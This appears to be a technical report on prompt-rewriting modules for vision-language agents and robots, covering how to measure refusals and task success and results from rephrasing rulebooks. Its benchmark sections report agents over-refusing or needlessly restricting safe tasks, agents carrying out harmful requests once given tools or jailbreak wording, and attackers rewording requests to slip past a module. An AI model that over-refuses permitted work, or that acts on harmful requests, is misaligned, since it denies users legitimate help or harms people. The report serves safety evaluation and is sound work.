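# Prompt-rewriting modules for vision-language agents: effects on safety and task success

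## What a prompt-rewriting module is and where it sits in an agent

A prompt-rewriting module is software that sits between a person and an AI agent. It changes or clarifies the person's instruction before passing it to the agent, and leaves the agent's underlying model unmodified. In a vision-language agent, that model is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. The VLM processes images of a scene or screen and chooses actions step by step to carry out the instruction. Developers want the module to make the agent decline more harmful requests and complete more acceptable ones.

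### How the agent works

The agent runs in a loop. It receives an instruction and an image, chooses an action, receives a new image showing the result, and chooses again.

In a computer-use agent, which operates a computer or phone through its screen, the image is a screenshot and the action is a click, a scroll or typed text. *OpenCUA* (2025), an open project on such agents, represents a run as one instruction followed by alternating screen states and actions, ending with an action that declares success or failure. Each action depends on the instruction and all earlier states and actions, so changing one word of the instruction can affect every action in the run.

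The developer's own program runs this loop, even when the model is a closed commercial one. In Google's *Computer Use*, the documentation for its browser-control model, the developer's code sends the user's goal to the model, receives a proposed action such as a click at given coordinates, carries it out, and sends back a new screenshot with the current web address. OpenAI's *Computer use* and Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describe the same cycle, and with all three companies' tools the model can return several actions in one reply. A design that rewrites the instruction "at every step" therefore needs to define a step, because one call to the model may cover a click, a typed line and a closing screenshot. The rewriting module is part of what Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvolve*, call the harness, meaning the editable parts around a model, such as its instructions, skills and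 memory.

The other main case is a robot that runs on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Developers usually build a VLA by training a VLM further on robot data (*Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*, 2026). The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) represents the VLA as a probability distribution over the next movement, given the images so far, the instruction and, in some systems, the robot's joint positions. Many VLAs predict a short sequence of movements at a time. The robot carries out the first part, takes new images, and queries the model again.

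Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the announcement of a household VLA, shows how much a robot's performance depends on the text it receives. When the company's staff gave the robot the bare command "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", it made a few false starts and finished only part of the job. When they talked it through the job one step at a time, it did much better with the same weights. The company then trained a separate model to produce the step-by-step commands in place of the staff.

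A computer-use agent can reply in words, so it can decline an instruction or ask about it. In a robot controlled by a VLA that outputs only movements, a module in front of the VLA may be the only part of the system that can refuse an unsafe instruction.

### The module in symbols

Write x for the user's instruction, I₀ for the first image, Iₜ for the image at step t, and π for the frozen agent, meaning one whose model weights nobody changes. Without a module the agent computes its action as

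aₜ = π(x, Iₜ).

(Real agents also take earlier images and actions into account and choose with some randomness; the notation leaves both out.) A rewriting module is a function f that reads the instruction and an image and returns a new instruction. It can run once, before the first action:

x′ = f(x, I₀), and then aₜ = π(x′, Iₜ) for every t.

Or it can run at every step:

x′ₜ = f(x, Iₜ), and then aₜ = π(x′ₜ, Iₜ).

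Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, built a once-per-task module for simulated robot arms. It replaces the instruction with wording that the VLA handles better. Wording can matter a great deal to a VLA. One called π0.5 turned on a stove in every trial when told to "switch on the stove", but in only 2% of trials when told to "switch on the hot plate". Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, built an every-step module and ran it in simulation and on a physical arm. A small VLM looks at the current camera image and writes a new command each time the robot replans. A separate predictor estimates from the opening image whether the new commands will help. If the estimate is too low, the robot keeps the user's own sentence, which means f can return x unchanged.

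The once-per-task module adds only one model call, but it can't account for what happens after the robot starts to move. The every-step module can respond to those events, though it adds a call at each replan. With this approach, Jeong and colleagues saw their robot recover from mistakes in ways it did not when the prompt was rephrased only at the start.

Both teams score success against the user's original task, not the module's rewritten prompt. Otherwise, a module could earn a perfect score by rewriting every request as "stay still". This rule doesn't make sense for harmful requests, because the agent should fail the original task, which is one reason to measure safety and success separately.

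### Four operations that share a name

Papers use words like "rewrite", "reframe" and "guard" loosely to refer to at least four different operations. One household instruction can go through all four. In *SafeMind* (2025), a study of safety in embodied agents (agents that act in a physical or simulated space), a user says "put the heavy vase on the table" while a cat is lying there. The module's texts below are illustrations.

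When a module replaces the instruction, the agent never sees the user's sentence. The module looks at the image and sends a new instruction with the same goal, such as "put the heavy vase on the empty end of the table, away from the cat". Watts and Cui's module works this way, and so does part of *VLA^2* (2025), a robot system that swaps unfamiliar words in an instruction for ones in the robot's known vocabulary. Replacement can also restore a detail that the user left out. In *VagueBench* (2026), an embodied agent handled "wash the cabbage in the sink" correctly but targeted objects such as the faucet when "in the sink" was removed.

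Replacement can change the goal too. "Put the vase on the floor" is a different task, which is safer for the cat but may be useless to the user. Watts and Cui's definition admits only rephrasings that preserve the goal. *ReFrame* (Jiang, Rong and colleagues, 2026) changes the goal deliberately. Its module, which was tested on chat models, first decides whether a request is unsafe. It keeps the task of a safe request and turns an unsafe one into a related safe request, for example one about prevention or a lawful alternative. It can also withhold the image from the model. A chat model can respond without the image, but an agent can hardly act without it, so this part of the method does not carry over.

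Adding safety guidance leaves the user's instruction unchanged and places other text beside it. For example, "put the heavy vase on the table" might be accompanied by "before you put anything down, check that no person or animal is in the way". *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025) includes such a reminder as a fixed block in the agent's prompt, beside the system prompt, the worked examples and the task. OpenAI publishes similar paragraphs for developers to adapt for computer-use agents, such as when to confirm a purchase or a deletion. The agent still has to do the checking. Mao and colleagues warn that a weak frozen model may not reliably follow elaborate outside instructions, and that the influence of these instructions can fade over many steps.

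The module can also send a question back to the user, such as "There is a cat on the table; shall I wait, or use the sideboard?" The agent then does nothing until the user answers. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025), a robotics paper, gives the standard example, in which a user says "Give me the mug" when several mugs are on the table.

When the module blocks a request, the agent never receives it and the user gets a refusal message. Blocking is right for "drop the vase on the cat" but a poor choice for the earlier vase request, which is reasonable and risky only because of the state of the table.

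The names a method gives its actions don't reliably show which operation it performs. *SHIELD* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) sorts each request to a chat model into a category of harm and attaches one of three actions, named BLOCK, REFRAME and FORWARD. All three add sentences to the user's input without changing the input itself, so in the terms used here SHIELD only adds safety guidance. With SHIELD in place, LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, still fulfilled 56% of the harmful test requests, down from 68%. If BLOCK had kept requests from reaching the model, it would have fulfilled none of the requests with that label.

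### Two neighbours of the module

Offline optimisation of a system prompt also changes text and leaves the model frozen, but it happens before users send any requests. The developer tries variants of a standing prompt on sample tasks and keeps the best, and every later request gets the same text. The safety prompt in SafeEvolve is partly optimised this way. A program proposes one edit at a time from the records of past runs, and keeps it only if it improves results on a set of tasks without harming safety or ordinary performance. A system can also combine offline optimisation with rewriting. Watts and Cui's rephrasing rules come from an offline process, but the module that applies them reads each new instruction and the scene in front of the robot, so it counts as a rewriting module.

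*PRewrite* (Kong, Amba Hombaiah and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of a learned rewriter. It works offline, rewriting the standing instruction ("answer the question") without looking at the individual question. One language model rewrites the prompt for another, frozen one, and is trained by reinforcement learning with the frozen model's task score as the reward. The best rewritten prompt raised accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 29.9% to 53.6%, but added almost nothing on a sentiment test where the first prompt already scored 96.3%. The tests involved only text, with no agent and no harmful requests.

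A runtime guard sits at the end of the loop, outside the model, and checks each proposed action before it takes effect. In Google's service for its computer-use model, an internal safety system can allow an action, require the user's confirmation, or block it. *RoboSafe* (2025) stops hazardous actions by embodied agents before they happen, and *EMBGuard* (2026) trains a small separate model to judge a scene image together with the agent's proposed action. If the table is empty when the user speaks and the cat jumps up a minute later, a module that ran only once at the start will miss the cat, but a guard that checks the scene before the robot lowers the vase can still detect it.

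### Why developers want an add-on

The simplest reason to use a prompt-rewriting module is that many developers cannot modify the model. Jiang and colleagues point out that closed commercial models are available only through an API or a web page, which rules out retraining and methods that read the model's internal states. They add that safety training is expensive to maintain and slow to adapt to new attacks. A rewriting module needs only the input text, and its owner can change it in an afternoon.

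Although the agent needs no retraining, building the module may take a lot of data and computation. Watts and Cui derived their rules from 5,453 scored task-phrase pairs, and each pair on a simulated task took 36 robot runs. Jeong and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter VLM to write the commands.

Developers also hope to build one module and put it in front of several agents. There is some support for this in safety. Jiang and colleagues placed the same module before GPT-4.1, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-Flash, all used as chat models, without modifying any of them. The case is weaker for modules that correct wording, because the wordings that cause trouble depend partly on the agent. Changing "plate" to "dish" lowered success for both robot models that Watts and Cui studied, by 19 points for one and 56 for the other. But adding a colour to an object's name often helped π0 when the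 noun was missing from its training data, while it only lowered success for π0.5, which was tested on a different benchmark. A developer who moves such a module to a new robot will probably have to redo at least some of the tuning.

### Two aims that can pull apart

The rest of this report uses three measures. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the agent declines. Over-refusal is declining an acceptable request. The task success rate is the share of acceptable tasks that the agent completes.

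An agent can fail to carry out a harmful request without refusing it. Ren and colleagues therefore sort a chat model's answers to harmful requests into refused, fulfilled and non-following, where the output is meaningless or irrelevant. A robot that attempts something dangerous but drops the object on the way belongs in the non-following category. Their results for Llama 3.2 Vision show why this category is needed. Without SHIELD, the model fulfilled 6% of harmful requests and gave a non-following answer to 73%, which leaves 21% refused. With SHIELD's added guidance, refusals rose to 52%, but the share of harmful requests fulfilled also doubled to 12%.

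That result hints at one way the aims conflict. Anything that helps a model understand instructions may also help it with harmful ones. Unless something stops it, a module that clarifies muddled household commands will also clarify a command to put bleach in the kettle.

The other conflict comes from over-refusal. A model pushed to decline dangerous requests tends to also decline requests that only look dangerous. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a measurement in which one earlier safety-training method raised a chat model's refusal rate on a set of harmless requests from 21% to 95%. Guidance in a prompt can have a similar effect. Even a separate safety check can reduce the number of tasks an agent finishes, as *SafeMind* found on a small scale when it added a stricter review of the agent's plans. In the vase example, an agent whose prompt emphasizes heavy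 objects and animals may leave the vase where it is even when the cat is asleep in another room.

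## Measuring refusals and task success with and without a module

To learn what a module does, a developer must first measure the agent without it. This baseline is easy to get wrong, because a model that refuses harmful requests in chat may carry them out once it has tools, and an agent may leave a harmful task unfinished because it is bad at the task rather than because it refused.

### Refusing in chat and refusing in action

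*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma et al., 2026) tested eleven VLMs on harmful requests with images, such as how to pickpocket the person in a photo. The models answered directly in one condition and could first call four tools in the other. These tools label objects in the image, zoom in on part of it, read its text or run code on it. GPT-5.2 then labeled each answer as a refusal or not, and its labels matched human annotators' labels on 97 of 100 sampled answers.

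Every model refused less often with tools on all three sets of test requests. The share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse rose by 5.7 percentage points on average. It rose least for GPT-5.4, from 14.6% to 16.8%, and most for GLM-5V-Turbo, from 38.7% to 51.3%. The share also rose without the researchers' own tool loop, from 33.1% to 48.2% for Gemini-3-Flash when they switched to Google's built-in version with image tools.

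The content of the tool results seems to matter little. When the researchers replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image, the failure rate stayed at about 34%. Takehi and colleagues suggest that the user's request loses influence as tool results pile up after it. Failures did rise with the number of tool calls, but this is weak evidence, because a model that refuses at once doesn't need to call a tool. Repeating the user's request and image just before the final answer was a better test, and it reduced failures in every model, by 7.6% on average. Although this repetition adds text rather than rewriting the prompt, the result suggests that the text from a module that runs once, at the start, may lose some of its effect over a long run.

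These models used tools only to examine a picture, and their final output was text. The researchers also did not measure performance on acceptable requests, so it is unknown how much, if at all, repeating the request reduces it.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, scored agents' actions directly. The agents were language models that used text and mock software tools, but no images, in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals and finance. Each harmful request asked for something the field's rules forbid, such as patients' records from a drug trial. Most of these requests used a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get past a model's refusals. A program checked whether the agent attempted a forbidden tool call and, separately, whether its final message contained a refusal.

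Every request ran under three system prompts. The neutral prompt told the agent to use its tools to help the user. The safety prompt added a paragraph telling the agent to verify that each action was authorised and, if a request seemed to break privacy rules, to explain itself instead of proceeding. The tool-encouraging prompt urged the agent to call tools proactively. The table gives the share of harmful-request runs in which the agent attempted no forbidden call.

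| Model | Neutral | With safety guidance | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

The guidance helped every model, and GPT-5.2 gained 42 points from one paragraph. The data come from February 2026, and several of these models now have successors, so the pattern is more useful than the individual scores.

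Agents sometimes attempted a forbidden call and then refused the task in their reply. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 ended 266 runs with a refusal, and in 211 of those (79%) it had attempted a forbidden call. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figure was 7%. Even with safety guidance, the six models together produced 219 such runs, about 5% of the total. In some of them, the agent may have opened the data before declining to pass it on. A late refusal has some value when the harm comes from disclosing data, but none when the agent has already deleted a file. Cartagena and Teixeira also cite an earlier test by Kumar and colleagues, in which a browser agent running on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks that people had reworded, although the model refused the same requests in chat.

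An evaluator should therefore score both the tool-call log and the messages, and record attempted calls separately from their effects. In a third of the runs in *Mind the GAP*, a runtime guard blocked forbidden calls. The agents attempted such calls about as often as they did without the guard, but under the neutral prompt private data reached their final messages less often, by 6 to 31 percentage points depending on the model. A developer who tests a module behind such a guard and counts only the effects may attribute to the module a reduction that the guard caused.

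### When low harm means low skill

Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs under the neutral prompt, largely because it made no tool call in 74% of all runs under that prompt. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. DeepSeek V3.2 became safer when the prompt urged it to use tools, mostly because its share of runs without any tool call rose from 7% to 35%.

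An agent can score perfectly on safety by doing nothing, so a safety score needs to be reported with a measure of task success. *Mind the GAP* includes legitimate requests, but it scores them on whether the agent made a forbidden call (3.8% of runs did), not on whether it completed the task. The table above therefore doesn't show whether the safety paragraph reduced task completion, or by how much.

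A robot can also appear safe because it is bad at completing tasks. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in a simulated home with 300 hazardous instructions and 300 safe counterparts of about the same length. For example, one hazardous instruction is to microwave an egg, which can explode, and the safe version is to microwave a potato. An agent design called ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with actions, refused 10% of the hazardous tasks and completed 42% when it ran on GPT-4. When it ran on Llama3-8B, a much smaller model, it refused none and completed 4%, so it would seem about ten times safer than with GPT-4 if we counted only completed hazardous tasks.

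Yin and colleagues use a simple model to separate skill from caution. Let θ be the agent's planning ability, meaning its success rate on the safe tasks that it does not refuse. Let α be its awareness of danger, meaning the chance that it detects the hazard in a hazardous task that it has not refused, and so fails on purpose. Then

P(success on an unrejected hazardous task) = θ(1 − α).

In other words, the agent completes the hazardous task only if it is able to do it and does not notice the danger.

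Suppose an agent completes 60% of safe tasks, so θ = 0.60, and 45% of the hazardous tasks that it does not refuse. Then 0.45 = 0.60(1 − α), so α = 0.25. Of every 100 unrefused hazardous tasks, the agent completes 45, fails 40 because it can't do them (1 − θ), and fails 15 on purpose (θα). Without the safe tasks for comparison, all 55 failures could be mistaken for caution.

The formula also predicts that a module that only improves the wording of instructions will increase harm. If θ rises from 0.60 to 0.80 while α stays at 0.25, success on hazardous tasks rises from 45% to 60%, even though the agent is as cautious as before. A module that garbles instructions has the opposite effect. If θ falls to 0.40, success on hazardous tasks falls to 30%, and a developer who tracks only completed harm will think the module is working.

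The estimate of α assumes that the hazardous and safe tasks are equally hard, that ability and awareness are independent, and that failures on safe tasks come from poor planning. If the hazardous tasks were harder and the agent could do only 50% of them, the same observed 45% would give α = 0.10. A more capable model may also be better at noticing hazards, which would break the independence assumption. If a module makes the agent too cautious, some of its failures on safe tasks will be deliberate, so the estimate of θ will be too low. With each rate measured on 300 tasks, sampling error alone gives α in the worked example a 95% interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.37.

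SafeAgentBench's original scores are now mainly of historical interest, but one pattern in them still matters for rewriting. Of nine agent designs running on GPT-4, the best refused only 10% of the explicitly hazardous tasks. The researchers also wrote some hazardous tasks at four levels of abstraction, from concrete (put eggs in the microwave and turn it on) to abstract (cause harm). ReAct refused 19% of the most concrete versions and 48% of the most abstract ones. A module that spells out vague instructions could therefore make agents less likely to refuse harmful requests, although the benchmark did not include such a module.

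*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models, again without a module. Each model received an instruction with either one generated image or a short series of frames, and chose how a robot should respond. The robot could proceed, refuse, ask a question or proceed under stated constraints. With a series of frames, it could also recover from a failed attempt or hand over to a human. The table shows two kinds of error for four of the sixteen models.

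| Model | Harmful goals it chose to pursue: one image | Harmful goals it chose to pursue: series | Safe tasks it restricted: one image | Safe tasks it restricted: series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.2% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.4% | 1.3% | 41.7% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 16.9% | 78.5% | 22.3% | 10.5% |
| RoboBrain2.0-3B | 0.4% | 34.2% | 96.2% | 35.1% |

The strongest closed models almost never chose to pursue a plainly harmful goal, but they restricted a large share of tasks that were safe to carry out as asked. Restrictions include unnecessary questions and constraints as well as over-refusals. In an agent built on one of these models, a module has little room to reduce acceptance of openly harmful commands and much more room to restore acceptable tasks. A small open model such as Qwen3.5-2B has the opposite problem. RoboBrain2.0-3B, a small model for robots,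 matched GPT-6 Astra on harmful goals with single images but restricted nearly every safe task.

Cui and colleagues scored individual decisions and did not run a robot or a simulator, so their results don't show whether an agent that correctly chose to proceed would have completed the task.

### What a fair test needs

The basic comparison runs the same frozen agent with the module on and off, keeping the tasks, tools, system prompt and step limit the same. The baseline must come from the exact agent that will receive the rewritten instructions, including any fine-tuning for agent tasks, since that fine-tuning can itself weaken refusals. A third condition is also worth adding, in which the agent gets a fixed paragraph of safety guidance and no module. In *Mind the GAP*, one such paragraph raised GPT-5.2's score by 42 points. If a module does no better than the fixed paragraph, the extra model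 call is hard to justify.

Each harmful task needs an acceptable partner that looks similar and is about as hard. Otherwise a module could score well by blocking anything that mentions knives or passwords. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri et al., 2026) uses such partners, called safe twins, to test language-model agents that work with software tools over many turns. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a prohibited action in 4% of adversarial runs and finished 74% of the safe twins. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 7% and 98%. Which model is better depends on how bad the prohibited actions are, and a test without the twins would not have shown this tradeoff. The pairs should also include requests that are risky only because of the scene, like the one about the vase and the cat.

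*BLINDSPOT* sorts every run into one of five outcomes, which is a good starting point for testing a module:

- **Safe completion:** the agent finishes a permitted task.
- **Correct refusal:** it refuses, blocks or safely redirects a prohibited one.
- **Unsafe completion:** it carries out or enables a prohibited action.
- **Over-refusal:** it refuses or needlessly restricts a permitted task.
- **Indeterminate:** a broken tool or some other technical fault prevents a clear result.

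For a robot, the list also needs Ren and colleagues' non-following category, to hold attempts that fail through lack of skill.

The test tasks must not be ones used to develop the module. If its developer wrote the rewriting rules after reading the agent's failures on certain tasks, a good score on those tasks shows only that the rules fit them. The test set should contain new scenes, objects and kinds of harm, because changing a few words does not make a task new.

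Each task needs several runs because agents' choices are partly random. In *BLINDSPOT*, the share of test configurations on which GPT-5.6 Sol failed rose from 3% with one run to 8% with five, and for GPT-4o it rose from 23% to 42%. But five runs of one task carry less information than single runs of five different tasks, and an interval that treats them as equivalent will be too narrow. Cartagena and Teixeira faced this problem because they ran each configuration three times. When they repeated the analysis with one run per configuration, 13 of their 16 significant differences between prompts remained significant. A developer can avoid the problem by resampling whole tasks rather than individual runs when computing the interval.

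Runs should also be long enough for late failures to appear. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe completion in *BLINDSPOT* was 5% when the interaction stopped after one turn and 22% when it ran to the end. Claude Opus 4.6's rate rose from 1% to 4% when the simulated attacker could read the agent's replies and adapt. An attacker facing a rewriting module can adapt similarly by watching what the agent does and rewording the request until the module lets the harmful part through.

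Finally, the judge should score each run against the user's original words, as Watts and Cui do and as Jeong and colleagues do, and should not see the rewrite. For a harmful request, the judge checks whether the agent did the harmful thing the user originally wanted. If the module turns "pour bleach into the kettle" into "put the bleach away", and the agent puts the bleach away, the run should count as a safe redirection but not as a completed task, because the user did not ask for the bleach to be put away.

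### A refusal component tuned on screen tasks

*MEGA-GUI* (Kwak, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds the right place to click on a computer screen. An optional component uses the screenshot to classify each instruction as possible or impossible on that screen, and blocks those classified as impossible. It does not rewrite instructions or add guidance. The researchers built this component by prompting Gemini 2.5 Pro and tested it on 54 infeasible instructions, such as clicking a button that is not there, and 510 feasible ones.

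| Version | Infeasible instructions caught | Feasible instructions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain yes-or-no prompt | 68.5% | 6.3% |
| Reasons first, then answers | 72.2% | 9.9% |
| Reasons first, with the image enlarged to twice its size | 78.0% | 5.3% |
| Reasons first, with added rules | 68.5% | 3.3% |

Kwak and colleagues chose the last version, whose rules tell the model to accept an instruction if the screen offers even slight evidence that it is possible. This version caught as many infeasible instructions as the plain prompt and rejected about half as many feasible ones. The choice between the last two versions involved a trade-off, since enlarging the image would have caught about five more infeasible instructions on this test set but rejected about ten more feasible ones. They chose to reject fewer feasible instructions because they preferred to avoid frustrating users.

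They compared all the versions on the same 564 instructions they used for the final scores, so the chosen version may do somewhat worse on new ones. There were also only 54 infeasible instructions. The chosen version caught 37 of them, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 80%, and the rejected version's score falls within that range.

A feasibility check does not test whether an instruction is harmful. The component would let through a command to delete every file in a folder, for example, as long as the delete button was on the screen. Kwak and colleagues leave detecting harmful instructions to future work. The same trade-off applies to safety checks. When Yin and colleagues placed a GPT-4 safety check between their simulated robot's planner and its controls, it stopped some hazardous actions but also rejected many safe tasks.

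### What the rates mean in use

About one in ten of MEGA-GUI's test instructions was infeasible. If only one in a hundred were, the chosen version would correctly reject about 7 of the 10 infeasible instructions in a set of 1,000 and wrongly reject about 33 of the 990 feasible ones. Harmful requests to a household robot or office agent are probably rare, so a developer should convert a module's rates into expected counts before deciding to use it.

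In an invented example, an agent receives 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful and 990 are acceptable. Without a module, it refuses 30% of the harmful requests and completes 80% of the harmful tasks it does not refuse. It completes 75% of the acceptable tasks. Adding a module raises the refusal rate for harmful requests to 80% but lowers the success rate on acceptable tasks to 72%.

Without the module, the agent refuses 3 harmful requests and attempts 7, of which it completes 7 × 0.80 = 5.6. With the module, it attempts 2 and completes 1.6, so the module prevents 4 harmful completions. The module also reduces completed acceptable tasks from 742.5 to 712.8, a loss of about 30.

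| | Harmful tasks completed, of 10 | Acceptable tasks completed, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| No module | 5.6 | 742.5 |
| Module, with success falling to 72% | 1.6 | 712.8 |
| Module, with success rising to 78% | 1.6 | 772.2 |

The developer loses between seven and eight useful tasks for each harmful completion prevented. That is worthwhile if the harmful tasks would start fires or empty bank accounts, but probably not if they would only produce rude emails. The share of harmful requests matters just as much. If it were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the developer would lose about 75 useful tasks for each harmful completion the same module prevented.

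If the module also makes instructions clearer, and success on acceptable tasks rises to 78%, the trade-off disappears. The agent still completes 4 fewer harmful tasks, and it completes about 30 more useful ones. Clearer instructions might also help the agent with the 2 harmful tasks it still attempts, but if its success on those rose from 80% to 90%, it would complete only 1.8 instead of 1.6. With a module that clarified instructions but left the refusal rate at 30%, the agent would attempt 7 harmful tasks and complete 6.3, more than it did without the module.

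A small test would detect the rise in refusals in this example but could easily miss the drop in task success. A few dozen harmful tasks are enough to show that refusals have risen from 30% to 80%. To reliably detect a fall in success from 75% to 72%, a developer would need about 3,400 independent runs with the module and as many without it, or somewhat fewer if both conditions use the same tasks. With 300 runs in each condition, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points either way, so the test can't distinguish the module that loses 30 useful tasks from the one that gains 30.

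## Rewriting an instruction into wording the agent can follow

A robot that has the skill for a task may still fail if the user's instruction uses the wrong noun. Before building their rewriting module, Watts and Cui found that π0.5's success at turning on a stove fell from 100% to 2% when "hot plate" replaced "stove". They measured this in LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. The evidence in this section comes from VLAs, mostly in simulation, and covers only acceptable tasks.

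### How much the wording matters

*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) tested seven VLA configurations on 4,092 paraphrases of LIBERO instructions. All the tasks start from the same scene, so only the instruction shows which task the user wants. Every configuration did worse on the paraphrases, by 23 to 52 percentage points, and π0.5 fell from 97.6% to 71.4%. Renaming the object, for example by calling the stove a "range", lowered success the most, by 20 to 51 points compared with paraphrases that kept the original name. Indirect requests also lowered success, from an average of 82.7% when the action was worded as in training to about 48% for questions and hints such as "The stove is still off".

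In 80% to 96% of the failures, the arm's path differed widely from its path in successful attempts. Kim and colleagues infer that the VLA had misidentified the task rather than performed the right one badly. A rewriting module can't make the arm more dexterous, but it could help with misidentified tasks by changing how they are described.

Changing the language of the request has a similar effect. In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) translated LIBERO into ten languages and found that success dropped by 30–50% on non-English instructions. A possible cause is that strong visual cues overwhelm the sparse text signal, so the model overfits to particular phrasings, as Zhan, Chen and colleagues argue in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*.

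Watts and Cui looked for pairs of instructions that differ by a single edit. They ran each phrase 72 times on π0, an older VLA, and 50 times on π0.5. On one task, π0 succeeded 69% of the time with "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" and 8% without the word "purple". Using "pepsi" instead of "soda" raised the success rate by 39 percentage points, and changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised it by 44.

They counted a difference as significant at p < 0.05 and did not correct for the number of comparisons. Chance would produce about 21 significant differences among the 426 candidate pairs for π0.5. It can't explain a gap between 100% and 2%, but it may explain some of the smaller gaps. On tasks from π0.5's fine-tuning data, 44% of the pairs showed a significant gap of at least 18 points. On other tasks the figure was 5%, which is no more than chance could produce.

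A second test supports the same conclusion. Convoluted wording cut π0.5's success from 97% to 47% on tasks it was fine-tuned on, but only from 52% to 48% on tasks it wasn't, a difference too small to measure reliably. Watts and Cui suggest that the model's behaviour depends on the instruction only where training has taught it to. If so, a rewriting module can help less on unfamiliar tasks, at least for this VLA.

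### From scored phrasings to a rulebook

The main experiments use π0 in SIMPLER, a simulator that reproduces real robot setups. Other researchers had already fine-tuned this copy of π0 on paraphrased instructions, so the module had to fix the problems that remained after that training. Of the 20 tasks they could simulate, Watts and Cui set 12 aside for the final test. They gathered evidence on the other 8 and on 208 tasks that existed only as recordings of a real robot arm.

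For each of these tasks, a Gemini model wrote seven natural phrasings and two "adversarial" ones, which here means convoluted rather than harmful. The researchers scored a phrase on a simulated task by its success rate over 36 runs. They couldn't run the recorded tasks, so they used a substitute:

gripper error = average of |predicted gripper value − recorded gripper value|

The average covers four frames from each of 16 recordings. A low error means that, given this phrase, the VLA would open and close the gripper much as the recorded robot did. On tasks with both measures, the correlation between gripper error and success had a magnitude of 0.54, so the error accounts for only about 29% of the variation in success between phrasings. Most of the evidence tasks rely on this rough measure.

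Watts and Cui report that their 5,453 scored pairs come from 228 tasks, but 8 and 208 add up to 216. The difference of 12 equals the number of held-out tasks. Watts and Cui state that no held-out task entered the evidence, so this looks like a counting error rather than a leak of test data.

Next, a panel of Claude models turned the scores into rules. Three studied the evidence from different angles, a fourth criticised their proposals, and a fifth merged the results into a rulebook of 10 to 20 rules. Some rules are general, such as never replacing a common noun with a near-synonym ("keep 'plate', not 'dish'"). Others are specific substitutions, such as replacing "onto" with "on" and "into" with "in". Another rule forbids changing "coke" to "cola", "soda" or "can".

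A fixed rule can't suit every task. Adding "purple" to "eggplant" gained 61 points on one task and lost 30 on another. In SIMPLER, adding a colour gained 42 points for "black keyboard" but lost 22 for "yellow plate". When Watts and Cui later asked for rules that hold on every task, the resulting rulebook changed little and didn't improve results. Rules that help on average did better, but they will make some tasks worse.

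At deployment, the module makes two model calls before the robot moves. Gemini 3.5 Flash looks at the user's instruction and the scene image and writes a short piece of reasoning about them. A second model receives the instruction, the rulebook and this reasoning, and writes the new instruction. In the notation of the first section, with r for the reasoning and R for the rulebook,

r = g(x, I₀) and x′ = f(x, r, R).

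The second model never receives the image. If there are two bowls on the table and the reasoning mentions only one, it has no information about the other.

### What the rules gained

Watts and Cui tested the module on the twelve held-out tasks with three sets of phrases. A Gemini model wrote 72 convoluted phrases and 186 natural ones. The other 363 came from 37 survey submissions by people aged 11 to 85, who watched a video of each task and wrote how they would ask a child, an adult and a robot to do it. The researchers kept the typing errors.

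The table shows results for the best type of rulebook, which used evidence only from tasks outside π0's fine-tuning data. The gains are relative to the success rates in the first row.

| | Convoluted phrases | People's phrases | Model's natural phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without a module | 24.5% | 23.0% | 26.0% |
| Gain, Claude as rewriter | +26.0% | +21.7% | +20.5% |
| Gain, Gemini as rewriter | +26.5% | +20.3% | +17.8% |
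| Gain, Qwen3.5-9B as rewriter | +24.4% | +25.2% | +16.1% |

The module raised success rates by about 4 to 6.5 percentage points, which is a relative gain of 16% to 27% because the starting rates were low. With Claude as the rewriter, success on people's phrases rose from 23% to about 28%, so the robot still failed nearly three times in four. Success was higher, at 36.1%, with the benchmark's standard wording and no module, although that figure comes from one phrase per task.

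Rephrasing without the rulebook produced some of the gain. As a control, Watts and Cui had the same models rephrase instructions with one generic rule in place of the rulebook. This didn't help with convoluted phrases, so the rulebook accounts for all of the gain there. On natural phrases written by a model, generic rephrasing with Claude produced about three quarters of the gain, and the rest could be chance (p = 0.09). On phrases written by people, the rulebook added a further 6% to 11%, depending on the rewriter.

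Results on a new task are probably less certain than the reported p-values suggest, for two reasons. First, the significance tests treat each phrase as a separate case, but the 363 phrases from people describe only twelve tasks. Second, repeating the distillation on the same evidence changed success by 0.7 to 5.1 points, with a median of 3, and the table averages three rulebooks. When the whole gain is about 5 points, a developer who distils only one rulebook could get much less than the average. Distilling several and choosing between them on tasks kept apart from the final test would be safer.

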